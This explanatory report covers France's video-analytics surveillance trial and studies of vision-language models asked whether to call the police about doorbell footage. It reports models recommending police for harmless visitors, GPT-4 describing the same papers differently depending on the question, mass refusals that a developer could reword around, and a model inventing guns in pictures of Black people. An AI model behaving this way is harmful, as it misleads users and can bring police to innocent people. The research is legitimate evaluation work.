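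The evaluation committee included members of parliament and independent experts on technology, data protection and civil liberties. It also included representatives of the police and transport companies that used the software. Committee members visited control rooms and questioned operators, but the statistics came from the software's users, who each chose how to count.

### Eight events and no names

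The law allowed the software only at sports, recreational and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and on the transport serving them. A decree of August 2023 listed what the software could look for:

- an abandoned object;
- a weapon, carried or used;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
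- a crowd movement, such as a surge;
- too many people in one place;
- the start of a fire.

Most of these events are easier to define visually than theft is. A camera can show someone on a railway track, and the operator already knows that passengers may not go there. Abandoned bags are harder, because a bag is abandoned only if its owner doesn't mean to come back.

The law banned biometric identification and any link to other databases. The software could report an abandoned bag but could not search for the person who had left it. The SNCF, France's national railway, and the RATP, which runs the Paris metro, had been preparing to test such searches in a European research programme called Prevent, matching people by the colour of their clothes and their general shape, without biometric data. They cancelled their 2024 tests because the new law didn't allow these searches.

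Between April and December 2024, the users ran the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The 800 is the sum of the most cameras each user analysed in a single test: about 300 each for the SNCF and the RATP, 190 for the Paris police and 17 for Cannes, the only town to take part. The RATP alone rotated its analysis among 830 cameras during the Olympics. Wintics supplied the software in and around Paris, and Videtics in Cannes. By January 2025 the users and the state had committed about €886,000 to the contract.

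### Setting up a camera

The suppliers trained the software in advance, and it did not keep learning from the footage it analysed. Staff could improve its results mainly through calibration, which meant adjusting the settings for each camera. They chose which events to detect, drew a detection zone on the image, and set a threshold, such as a number of people per square metre.

Drawing the zone is hard because a flat picture doesn't show depth. The RATP's cameras are typically about 2.6 metres above the platform and a little under 3 metres from its edge. In the image, the head of a person 1.7 metres tall lines up with a point on the ground about 2.9 times as far from the camera as their feet (2.6 ÷ (2.6 − 1.7)). Someone standing one metre out from the camera, nearly two metres from the edge, can therefore appear to have their head over the track.

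Staff can shrink the zone to avoid such alerts, but if they shrink it too much, the software may miss a person sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the track.

Another setting is the minimum delay between two alerts from the same camera about the same kind of event. The RATP reduced it to 30 seconds to avoid missing anything important on a busy network. With that delay, a maintenance crew working in a forbidden zone for ten minutes could set off 20 alerts. A longer delay would reduce the repeats, but it could suppress the alert for a second person entering the zone.

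Calibration can also go out of date. Staff set up many cameras in fine weather, then heavy rain at the start of the Olympics caused so many problems that they had to switch some off. At the Gare du Nord, a large Paris station, the SNCF added furniture for the Games, and the software reported it as abandoned objects. A knock to a camera also makes its calibration wrong, because the zone stays in the same part of the picture while the view changes.

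Each alert showed operators the type of event and which camera it came from, but did not put a box around whatever had triggered it. The RATP would have liked a box, while the SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being influenced by the software. A box saves time, but it also directs attention to one object and suggests what it is, as ZeroEyes's green box around a suspected gun does.

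### When a correct alert is no use

The Comité d'évaluation separates technical false alerts, which are mistakes, from operational false alerts, which correctly detect something of no interest. Its example of an operational false alert is an authorised worker on the tracks, much like the train drivers at Willesden Green.

An alert about an abandoned suitcase can be hard to class as correct or false. Software that raises an alert when a suitcase has had nobody beside it for a minute will also do so when the owner is standing next to it but just outside the camera's view. The suitcase isn't abandoned, but the alert matches what the camera shows, and the committee accepts that one could call this a successful detection. An operator can check for the owner on a neighbouring camera.

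Users therefore needed their own rules for judging alerts. The SNCF counted an object as relevant if its contents were hidden or it was dangerous in itself, which covered luggage, opaque bin bags and gas cylinders. It counted buckets and brooms as irrelevant, even when someone had left them behind.

The false-alert rate depends heavily on which alerts count as false. During the Olympics, the SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 (62%) were technical false alerts. Of the 102 correct ones, 81 were about cleaning equipment, which left 21 that the SNCF considered relevant. If the 81 operational false alerts are included, the rate rises to 92%.

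### Results by event

The table shows the main results for Paris and its region. The police figures cover only the Paralympics because the police compiled no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers weren't yet familiar enough with the software.

| Event | User and period | True alerts | False alerts | Share false | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
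| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 102 | 168 | 62% | 21 |
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 660 | 233 | 26% | not given |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 0% | not given |
| Crowd density | Police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 10% | not given |
| Wrong way | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% | not given |
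| Crowd movement | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% | not given |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | 43% | not given |

The software did much better at finding people in the wrong place than at finding abandoned objects. The figures for crowd movements and fires are too small to support any conclusion.

"Useful" means different things in different rows. For the RATP, it apparently means that operators passed the alert to the security control room, which they did with 14 of 2,085 alerts, or about one in 150. If each alert took half a minute to check, operators spent about 75 minutes for every alert they passed on. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding someone on a metro track, but too much for finding a crowd that staff on the platform can already see. Only one of the 305 correct density alerts was useful. The RATP says it passed on so few alerts because it already had many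 staff in its stations.

The police said that 55 of their 431 alerts led the control room to act, a far higher share than the RATP's. But the committee credits the software with only one police intervention in a situation that would otherwise have gone undetected. Most of the 55 actions were presumably minor or concerned something officers could have noticed anyway.

The SNCF's totals are slightly inconsistent. It says that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Given the object and density figures in the table, that would require at least 685 of the 714 forbidden-zone alerts to be correct. But the SNCF counted only 660 correct forbidden-zone alerts across six events, which seem to include the Olympics. If they do, at most 78% of the Olympic alerts were correct. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking of events, but it is a reason not to read much into small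 differences between users.

### Bags, crowds and fires

To recognise an abandoned bag, the software has to find the bag, check that nobody is with it and measure how long it has been unattended. The software can make a mistake at each step.

Of the SNCF's 168 false alerts, 94 were about station furniture and 35 about features of the environment, such as puddles, reflections and patches of light. Like abandoned bags, benches, signs and cleaning machines stay still for long periods with nobody beside them. Training the software on footage of the SNCF's own stations would probably have reduced these errors, but the rules of the trial did not allow the suppliers to collect footage for training.

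The software also sometimes treated a bag as abandoned because it failed to detect the owner. This could happen if the owner was sitting down, had their legs behind their luggage, or wore clothes similar in colour to the floor or wall. More seriously, the software sometimes mistook a seated or motionless person for an object, and the committee mentions homeless people in particular. This is more likely to happen to someone who sits in a station all day than to a passenger walking through. An operator who looks at the picture should notice the error, but repeated alerts could still draw security staff to people who are simply staying in one place.

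The software also missed bags because it could not tell people apart. If an owner walked away and a stranger then stood nearby, it could treat the stranger as the owner. It worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is rare in a busy station. Prevent's clothing comparison might have reduced these misses, so in this case the strict limit on following individuals probably made detection less accurate.

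Crowd-density detection has a different weakness, which is that people in tight crowds hide each other from the camera. The software counts the people in a zone and divides by its area, and users often set a high threshold, such as more than ten people at more than five per square metre. Twelve people in two square metres would exceed it, at six per square metre. But if three of them are hidden, the software counts nine, or 4.5 per square metre, and raises no alert. More people are hidden as a crowd gets tighter, so the count becomes less reliable as the danger grows. The committee reports that the software had trouble counting tightly packed people, especially for the Paris police, and blames the height of their cameras. The software also did badly when cameras were too close to the crowd to show whole bodies.

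A surge is even harder to define. The software looks for a group of people moving together, but passengers leaving a train do that every few minutes. In one example from the SNCF, the software reported a crowd movement when people were walking unhurriedly in the same direction. The RATP avoided such alerts by setting a high speed threshold. It received one crowd-movement alert before the Olympics, at a Taylor Swift concert, and none during them. There may have been no surges during the Olympics, or the threshold may have been too high to detect them.

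Fire detection did badly in Paris and Cannes. The software mistook car headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and the glare from fountains at sunrise or sunset for fires. Detection of fallen people did no better. In Cannes, the software once mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls during calibration because the software confused people with any object of a similar size. Wintics said everyone had known about this weakness when the state signed the contract.

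### Cannes in May and December

Cannes first used its software at the film festival, from 14 to 26 May 2024. The 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, an average of about one every 30 seconds. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time. Officers processed 25,639 of the alarms, and none of these required anyone to go to the scene.

Only the detectors for forbidden zones and wrong-way movement worked. But every person the software found in a forbidden zone was a security guard at the festival hall, so these were false alerts in operational terms. The weapon detector reacted to an outstretched arm and to people scratching their noses. It also missed some of the guns police officers were carrying, especially those held close to the body.

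Results improved later in the year, when the town used the software at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. The Christmas market ran long enough for staff and the supplier to adjust the settings during the event. They chose fixed cameras that had a suitable resolution and were not too high, and raised the thresholds to reduce alerts. The interior ministry's representative during calibration was now a police officer who knew the area, and Videtics kept someone on call.

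At the Christmas market, the weapon detector also found the weapons of soldiers on anti-terrorism patrol, which it had missed in May. The higher thresholds can't explain this improvement, so the better camera positions and settings probably helped. The evidence consists of a few examples and the opinions of staff, who said that the results "made more sense" but still included many errors. The detector continued to mistake bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

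None of the weapons the committee names as correct detections was a threat. Besides the soldiers' weapons, the detector found children's toy guns and a blunt katana someone won at a fairground stall. Municipal officers went to check the sword, the only time in the Cannes trial that anyone went to the scene in response to an alert.

The software was less successful at the marathon. It had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and the supplier corrected the error only after the race.

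### What nobody measured

The evaluation contains many counts of false alerts but almost none of missed events. The committee asked users several times to check samples of footage for events the software had missed, but only some did so, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to leave bags, enter forbidden zones and simulate fires in front of the cameras. Such tests would have required few resources and given at least a rough estimate of recall.

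The software detected two police patrols in a forbidden area at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris. At the committee's request, the police checked whether other patrols had been there that day and found none. The software had therefore detected both patrols, which is encouraging, but two cases are far too few to establish a detection rate.

The SNCF compared its alerts with the incidents reported to its command centre, and found no incident of the relevant type on the cameras and dates in the trial. It also looked into overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon, another Paris station, on 30 July 2024, and found that none of the cameras set up to measure density had a view of the crowd. The software made no mistake, but it did not make passengers safer either, so a useful measure of recall would have to include events that no suitable camera covers.

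The thresholds add to the uncertainty because users sometimes set them high to avoid disturbing operators, which may partly explain a low number of false alerts. The SNCF's perfect score on crowd density is based on five alerts, and nobody knows how many dense crowds the system missed.

The Olympics were also an unusual time to test whether the software was useful. Police officers, soldiers, private guards and volunteers filled the venues, so someone on the spot usually noticed a problem before an operator could react to an alert. At one stadium, police had put a camera linked to the software in front of a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The software might be more useful on an ordinary evening with few staff, but there might be nobody free to respond. The SNCF left out stations where no one could arrive in time.

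### "Limited but real"

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software's operational benefit was limited but real. It found very few interventions that depended on the software, relative to the money and equipment involved. The SNCF had seven: three before the Olympics, three during them and one during the Paralympics. Its share of the contract was about €238,000, or roughly €34,000 per intervention, not counting staff time. The cost per intervention would fall if the SNCF used the same settings for years, but it would rise if operators would have noticed some of the incidents without the software.

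Vaires-sur-Marne was the clearest success for the Paris police. The cameras covered a large area on the far bank of the river that was closed to the public and had no permanently stationed officers. Branches, animals and insects caused many false alerts, but almost any person there was worth checking. Patrols on bicycles could respond quickly, and a drone could take a closer look first. According to the committee, the RATP also halved its response time after an alert.

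France's human-rights commission had warned that operators might simply follow the software's alerts. That does not seem to have happened at the RATP, where staff passed on fewer than 1% of them. At the SNCF, an operator who received an alert saw someone in a closed railway tunnel, and security staff issued a penalty. The official record named the operator but did not mention the software, because a human had seen the offence on live video. This makes legal sense, but it means that people might never learn that software had first flagged them. The lawyers for the Kenwood students want police to know when a call began with a software alert, and people facing a penalty have at least as good a reason to know.

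In April 2024, two senators, Agnès Canayer and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, called for the trial to have a rigorous and objective framework that would record failures as well as successes. The committee's report partly meets that standard, since it describes failures openly but has little data on missed events. Blatrix Contat (2026), in *Rapport d'information sur le financement du déploiement de la vidéoprotection*, told the Senate's finance committee that evaluation of publicly funded street cameras in general is also still incomplete, and that information on their effectiveness is lacking. It is hard to say what the software adds if nobody knows how much an ordinary camera reduces crime or danger.

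La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that also opposes the software in shops, criticises more than its error rate. It argues that companies and politicians are introducing algorithmic surveillance in small steps that prevent a real public debate. It also says that the authorities interpret "risk" very broadly, since they have used the software at Taylor Swift concerts and ordinary football matches. The evaluation committee found that the trial as it stood did not infringe civil liberties in its design or use. These views are compatible, because a trial can follow its rules and still make wider use easier to introduce later.

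### From 2025 to 2030

The original trial ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it by adding an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council rejected the amendment because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission on another law. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the software worked or its use was acceptable.

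Parliament then restarted the trial through the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. The new trial period ends on 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. In committee at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, one speaker argued that the first trial had been too short but that an experiment shouldn't go on forever.

Four months after that law, parliament extended the trial again, to 31 December 2030, through RIPOST, the government's bill on everyday security. In its amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the government said that the purposes remained strictly the same: preventing terrorism and serious harm to people. Green members wanted to keep the 2027 date, and Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown the technique to be effective. That is fair for most of the eight events the software was meant to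 detect, although it detected people in forbidden zones fairly well.

The Assembly adopted the final text on 21 July 2026. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The new law also widens the trial in two ways, as La Quadrature du Net explains:

- The software no longer needs an event. The authorities can use it around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances.
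- An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat continues.

A ministerial order will list the buildings, but the list was still unknown in September 2026. La Quadrature du Net fears that renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. The law requires an authorisation to end when its conditions no longer apply, but a building permanently at risk would always meet those conditions.

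The dates support the group's argument about small steps, since a 2023 measure for one summer of sport now runs to the end of 2030 and covers places with no event. However, parliament had to vote on each extension, and the Constitutional Council blocked one. Longer use could answer some questions the first trial left open. The committee found that results improved when staff had more time to adjust the settings. But longer use won't produce figures on missed events unless someone is required to collect them, and La Quadrature du Net points out that nobody has said whether the evaluation committee will continue.

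### Events, identities and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates identification much more strictly than event detection. It bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Software that counts a crowd or detects an abandoned bag does not identify anyone, so the ban does not cover it.

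The Act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The list includes biometric identification, emotion recognition and several police tools, such as software that assesses how likely a person is to commit a crime. It has no general entry for detecting events in public places, so most of the eight French events seem to fall outside it, as long as the software reports what is happening without assessing the people involved. Data-protection law still applies to the footage.

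French law is stricter on this point. The 2023 law requires representative training data, automatic records of alerts, human control and a test phase under realistic conditions. These requirements resemble the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A prefect must also authorise each use. A country with no such law could allow the same software with far fewer safeguards.

The boundary is less clear when software interprets behaviour. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which can include data about how they move. Under its introductory text, detecting an obvious gesture, such as a hand or arm movement, doesn't count unless the system uses the gesture to infer an emotion. A European version of the London trigger for raised arms would probably fall outside the high-risk list if it reported "arms raised", but with the same camera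 and model it could fall within the list if it reported that the person was angry or about to attack someone.

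## Doorbell videos and the decision to call the police

The French software could report only the eight events on its list. A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that takes images or video together with a written question and answers in words, so it doesn't need a list of events. A householder can give it doorbell video of a visitor and ask whether a crime is happening, or whether to call the police. Answering the second question requires judging what people should do as well as interpreting the footage.

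Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, asked three models both questions about real clips from Amazon's Ring cameras. The models were 2023 and early 2024 versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Their makers have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence of current models' error rates.

### Labelling 928 visits

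The clips came from Neighbors, an app on which Ring owners share footage with people nearby and with the police. The researchers used clips from 2019, recorded in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Each clip lasted less than a minute and showed only one person.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the clips. They recorded whether it was day or night, the visitor's apparent gender, and skin tone on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to light and dark. They then answered a series of questions about the visit, starting with whether the person broke into the home or a vehicle, or tried to, and then whether the person stole anything or tried to. Two people labelled each clip, and a third labelled the 40% on which they disagreed. The researchers dropped clips that still had no majority label or fitted none of their six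 activities, which left 928 of about 1,500.

Thefts and break-ins were counted as crimes, and 365 clips (39%) showed a crime. That share is far higher than in footage from an ordinary front door, because people use Neighbors mainly to post about crime and safety.

Like the UCF-Crime labels, the labels on these doorbell videos are judgements from footage. A labeller asked whether the visitor "steals" a package couldn't know whether the visitor was a neighbour who had agreed to take it in. When a model recommends calling the police about a clip labelled as having no crime, its recommendation therefore conflicts with the labellers' judgement, which may occasionally be wrong.

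The models received up to ten still frames from each clip, reduced to 512 by 512 pixels. Both prompts described the visitor as "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" and asked for a yes-or-no answer with a reason. The word "unfamiliar" may have encouraged suspicion, although it also describes most couriers. The researchers asked each question three times per clip, which gave 2,784 responses per model.

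### Calling the police about no crime

The models rarely reported a crime. Gemini never answered yes to "Is there a crime happening?" and gave an ambiguous answer 90% of the time. GPT-4 answered yes in 0.5% of the cases in which it gave an answer. The paper reports 12.3% for Claude, but its counts give 12.1%. Of Claude's 337 yes answers, 148 were about clips in which the labellers saw no crime.

When asked "Should the police be called?", the models gave very different answers. For clips without a crime, GPT-4 advised calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. The table groups the recommendations by what the labellers saw and leaves out GPT-4's refusals.

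| Labelled activity | Clips | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the entrance | 304 | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| Comes to the entrance and leaves at once | 177 | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| Talks to the resident | 82 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Steals something | 232 | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Breaks into a vehicle | 62 | 56% | 82% | 42% |
| Breaks into the home | 71 | 78% | 57% | 59% |

Gemini recommended calling the police more often for people who came to the door and left than for thieves. This is a serious practical fault, because couriers also come to the door and leave. Claude recommended calling the police slightly more often for someone talking to the resident than for someone breaking into a car.

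Jain and colleagues call the mismatch between answers to the two questions "norm inconsistency", but answering no to the first and yes to the second can be consistent. If there is a 20% chance that a man is checking a house before a burglary, it is reasonable to say that no crime is happening and still want a patrol to pass by. By the rule from the section on falls, acting can be worthwhile even when an alert is probably wrong.

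But caution can't explain the whole pattern, because a cautious but competent model would still recommend calling the police much more often for crimes than for other visits. Claude did so in 46.6% of responses about crimes and 43.0% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Of Claude's recommendations to call the police, 41% concerned a labelled crime, compared with the 39% expected from choosing clips at random. The figure was 49% for Gemini and 60% for GPT-4 when it answered.

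Sometimes the description of the facts also changed with the question. In one clip, the labellers saw a visitor waiting for someone to come to the door. When asked about a crime, GPT-4 described a person "simply standing near the door, checking or reading some papers". When asked about calling the police, it described someone going through "what looks like someone else's mail". A different tolerance for risk could justify different advice about the same papers, but not a different description of them.

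The recommendations would be even less useful at an ordinary door. If one visit in 1,000 is a crime and Gemini's rates stay the same, the householder would receive about 385 recommendations to call the police over harmless visits in every 1,000 visits, and at most one over the crime. The real number of false alerts might be lower, because people probably post the harmless visits that look strangest.

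### What counts as an answer

GPT-4 refused to answer 2,246 of the 2,784 police questions, or 81%, usually with a short apology. Jain and colleagues excluded these refusals because they contain no judgement about the video, and because a developer could probably get round them by rewording the question or asking again. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the model's underlying tendencies, but it makes GPT-4 appear to recommend calling the police far more often than a user would have found.

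The 11.9% figure comes from 44 recommendations to call the police in 371 answers about clips without a crime. GPT-4 refused to answer in another 1,318 cases involving such clips. Counting those refusals as responses that did not recommend calling the police lowers the rate to 2.6%. For clips with a crime, counting refusals the same way lowers the rate from 38.9% to 5.9%.

GPT-4 might also have treated the refused clips differently from the others. It refused 85% of the time when the labellers saw a crime and 78% of the time when they didn't. (The paper's text says that 21.4% of the refused clips showed a crime, but its counts give 41%.) All the published findings about GPT-4's police advice are based on the 257 clips for which it answered at least once.

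Gemini and Claude rarely or never refused, but they often gave ambiguous responses, which the researchers kept in the total. The published rates for the three models therefore differ in how missing answers are counted. The next table shows every rate with missing answers included in the total and with them excluded.

| Share of responses recommending the police | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
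| No crime, all responses | 2.6% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| No crime, only clear yes or no | 11.9% | 46.9% | 81.1% |
| Crime, all responses | 5.9% | 57.9% | 46.6% |
| Crime, only clear yes or no | 38.9% | 61.6% | 77.5% |

When Claude gave a clear answer, it recommended calling the police slightly more often for clips without a crime than for clips with one. Some of its "ambiguous" responses were also recommendations to call. In one about a theft, Claude hedged at length and then concluded that notifying the authorities would be reasonable. The 43.0% figure may therefore understate how often a householder would have concluded they should call.

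### Night, skin tone and neighbourhood

To find out what influenced the recommendations, Jain and colleagues used linear regression. The method treats each response as 1 if the model recommended the police and 0 if it didn't, then estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a 1 when the others stay the same:

$$P(\text{yes}) \approx a + b_{\text{activity}} + b_{\text{night}}N + b_{\text{dark}}D + b_{\text{white}}W + \dots$$

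Here *N* is 1 at night, *D* is 1 for a visitor with darker skin, and *W* is the share of white residents in the surrounding census tract, a small area used for US statistics. The remaining terms cover the visitor's gender and the area's median age, income, home ownership and house prices. The table gives some of the estimates in percentage points. Estimates in bold would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the factor had no effect.

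| Change | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night instead of day | **+48** | **+37** | **+33** |
| Darker instead of lighter skin | −1 | **−6** | +4 |
| Man instead of woman | +9 | +6 | +1 |
| White residents from 0% to 100% | **−31** | **−16** | −9 |
| Owner-occupied homes from 0% to 100% | +9 | **+22** | +9 |

Darkness had a larger effect than most activities did, and it explains some of the apparent skill in the earlier table. A vehicle break-in raised GPT-4's chance of recommending the police by 47 points compared with waiting at the door, but by only 17 points once the researchers controlled for night, skin tone and gender. GPT-4 seems to have been reacting largely to the dark, and it would react the same way to people who come home after sunset.

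No model recommended calling the police more often for darker-skinned visitors by a margin larger than chance could explain. Gemini recommended it slightly less often for them, partly because its answers about them were more often ambiguous. But the estimates are quite uncertain. For Claude, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point decrease to a 10-point increase, so a modest bias is still possible.

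The link between a neighbourhood's racial makeup and the models' recommendations surprised the researchers, because the prompts never mentioned a location. For two otherwise similar areas, one 70% white and the other 30% white, the estimates imply that GPT-4 would recommend calling the police about 13 percentage points less often in the whiter area, and Gemini about 6 points less often.

Gemini's raw rates, however, show the opposite pattern. When the labellers saw a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 64.7% of responses to clips from majority-white areas and 51.8% of responses to clips from other areas. Both results can be correct because the raw rates cover only clips with a crime, whereas the regression covers all clips and adjusts for other differences between areas, such as home ownership.

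Suppose one area is 80% white with 70% owner-occupied homes, and another is 40% white with 40% owner-occupied homes. By Gemini's estimates, the first area's larger share of white residents lowers its rate by about 6 points relative to the second, and its higher ownership raises it by about 7, so a simple comparison would show almost no gap. Whether the separate effects or the overall gap matters more depends on what residents object to. Those in minority areas might object to extra suspicion of harmless visitors, or to fewer warnings about actual crimes.

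The models may have inferred the type of neighbourhood from the houses, fences or cars in view. The visitors may also have differed in ways the labels don't record. In majority-white areas, GPT-4's explanations more often mentioned a "high visibility vest" or a handheld device. If those clips showed more uniformed couriers, GPT-4 had a good reason not to recommend calling the police, and the regression would wrongly attribute the difference to the neighbourhood. But phrases such as "casing the property" from Gemini and "individual lurking near someone" from Claude were more typical of minority areas, which is concerning even if uniforms explain part of the gap.

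The researchers tested five neighbourhood traits on three models, and three of the 15 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one. The finding should be repeated with new clips before anyone treats it as established, especially since a model's prior about the location could determine its answer when the footage is inconclusive.

The measured factors together explained 37% of the variation in GPT-4's recommendations, 25% in Gemini's and 10% in Claude's. The rest wasn't mainly random, since Claude gave a different type of answer to the same clip only 5.4% of the time. The study couldn't identify what in the pictures produced these consistent answers, but clothing, facial expressions and objects are all possible.

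### Judging facts and judging rules

In the Ring study, human labellers reported what happened in the videos, but only the models were asked whether to call the police. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) shows why factual labels can't simply replace judgments about what to do.

The researchers made up four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, and having any one of them broke the rule. For example, a dog was unsuitable if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, they chose 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people judge each one under each of two conditions.

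In the factual condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule to these answers, so a dog counted as a violation if someone answered "yes" to "large". In the normative condition, other people read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer. The two conditions would give the same results if deciding whether a dog broke the rule only required checking facts.

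People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, 38% of the photographs received significantly different judgements in the two conditions, rising to 63% among the photographs that people disagreed about most.

Asking three questions instead of one doesn't explain the whole gap between the factual and normative conditions. Three questions do give people more chances to say yes. If someone says yes to each of three borderline features 10% of the time, the combined rule reports a violation 27% of the time. But people in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling people in the factual condition what the judgements were for, such as whether clothes suited an office, didn't remove the gap.

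Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a small mistake in description, but saying that the dog breaks the building's rules may lead to someone losing their pet.

Models trained on factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgements than models trained on normative labels, and they wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For online comments, switching a small model from factual to normative labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, while using a larger model with the factual labels raised it by only 2.1 points.

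The participants were online workers, and the researchers deliberately chose items whose features were arguable, so the gap could be much larger or smaller for crime footage. The researchers also avoided features that depend on someone's intentions, which makes their rules easier to apply than the law of theft.

The Ring labels resemble the factual condition, because the researchers asked the labellers about activities and then applied a rule that counted theft and break-ins as crimes. If the labellers had been told that a yes would send the police to the address, fewer clips might have counted as crimes, and more of the models' recommendations would then have been mistakes. But "steals" is already a judgement, so the labellers may have given some benefit of the doubt anyway.

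A gap of this size can reverse a label. Suppose 60% of people say a man in a clip takes something that isn't his, but only 45% say the police should visit him. The clip is labeled a theft if the majority vote is on what he did, but gets no label if the vote is on whether to send the police. A detector trained on the theft label learns to report the man, and its developers count that report as correct.

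Crime datasets would be more useful if they separated descriptions of what happens in a clip from judgements about it. Some labellers could first describe the visible act, such as "picks up a parcel and walks away", and others could then judge the clip after being told the consequence of their judgement. Datasets should also include how many people gave each answer, so that models aren't trained to treat a 9–11 split like a unanimous verdict. However, asking for direct judgements also brings labellers' prejudices into the data.

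Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction with *SmartHome-Bench*, a collection of 1,203 home-camera videos made with the camera company Wyze. It has a separate label, "vague abnormal", for clips on which annotators couldn't agree because the context was missing. However, the researchers counted these clips as abnormal when they tested models, so a model that classed an ambiguous visitor as normal was marked wrong. Treating unclear clips as abnormal is sensible for a camera watching a baby's cot, but not for one used to judge a stranger at the door.

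### The same scene with a different person

Real clips differ in many ways, so researchers using regression can never be sure they have separated the effect of a person's appearance from everything else. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoided most of this problem by generating matched pictures. Each of their 50 scenes has four nearly identical versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman.

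Ten of the scenes could be either criminal or innocent. A person opening a window might be a burglar or the homeowner, and a person in a ski mask might be a robber or a skier. The researchers asked four research models from 2023 to choose between the two interpretations. They scored an innocent answer as 1, a criminal one as −1 and anything else as 0, then compared the average scores for Black and white people.

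None of the four models showed a statistically significant racial difference, but with only ten scenes, the test could easily have missed a small one. On other questions, all four were more likely to assign men the male-dominated job in a pair such as doctor and nurse, and two rated white people significantly higher in social status.

Racial differences also appeared when the models wrote freely about the ten crime scenes. The researchers asked for descriptions, stories and first-person accounts, and looked for words that a model used much more often for one group. In the pictures of a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man, but not the white woman, with crime or prison. One model, mPLUG-Owl, described guns that weren't there in pictures of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask. The pattern had exceptions, such as another model describing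 only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal.

These examples come from a few pictures and from prompts that encouraged invention, and a story about an imaginary person is very different from a security alert. Still, an invented gun could bring armed police to a house, and a test that only allows the answers "burglar" or "homeowner" would never reveal that error.

Fraser and Kiritchenko also could not have found an effect of the neighbourhood, because they kept the scene fixed and changed the person. Jain and colleagues argue that bias tests tend to reveal only the stereotypes researchers already have in mind. Placing the same visitor in front of different houses would directly test Jain and colleagues' neighbourhood result, although it would be hard to change how wealthy or white a street looks without changing anything else.

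### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Ring study using models from 2025 or 2026. Newer research covers parts of the question, mostly with still images or text.

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 1,505 photographs of faces. Nine of the multiple-choice questions concerned the law, such as whether the person posed a security threat or looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. These questions can't be answered from a face, so the correct reply was nearly always "Cannot tell". GPT-5.2 answered 86% of the legal questions correctly, compared with 46% for Qwen3-VL, a small open model, and 7% for the older Llama 3.2 Vision.

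Replying that someone was not a threat also counted as an error, so not every wrong answer was an accusation. Rates of unfavourable answers to the legal questions differed between racial groups by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Khazaie and colleagues warn that such a gap can still be large in relative terms. If a model calls 1% of one group suspicious and 3% of another, the gap is only 2 points, but it accuses the second group three times as often. The main problem they found was that models judged people of every group from their faces when they should have declined to answer.

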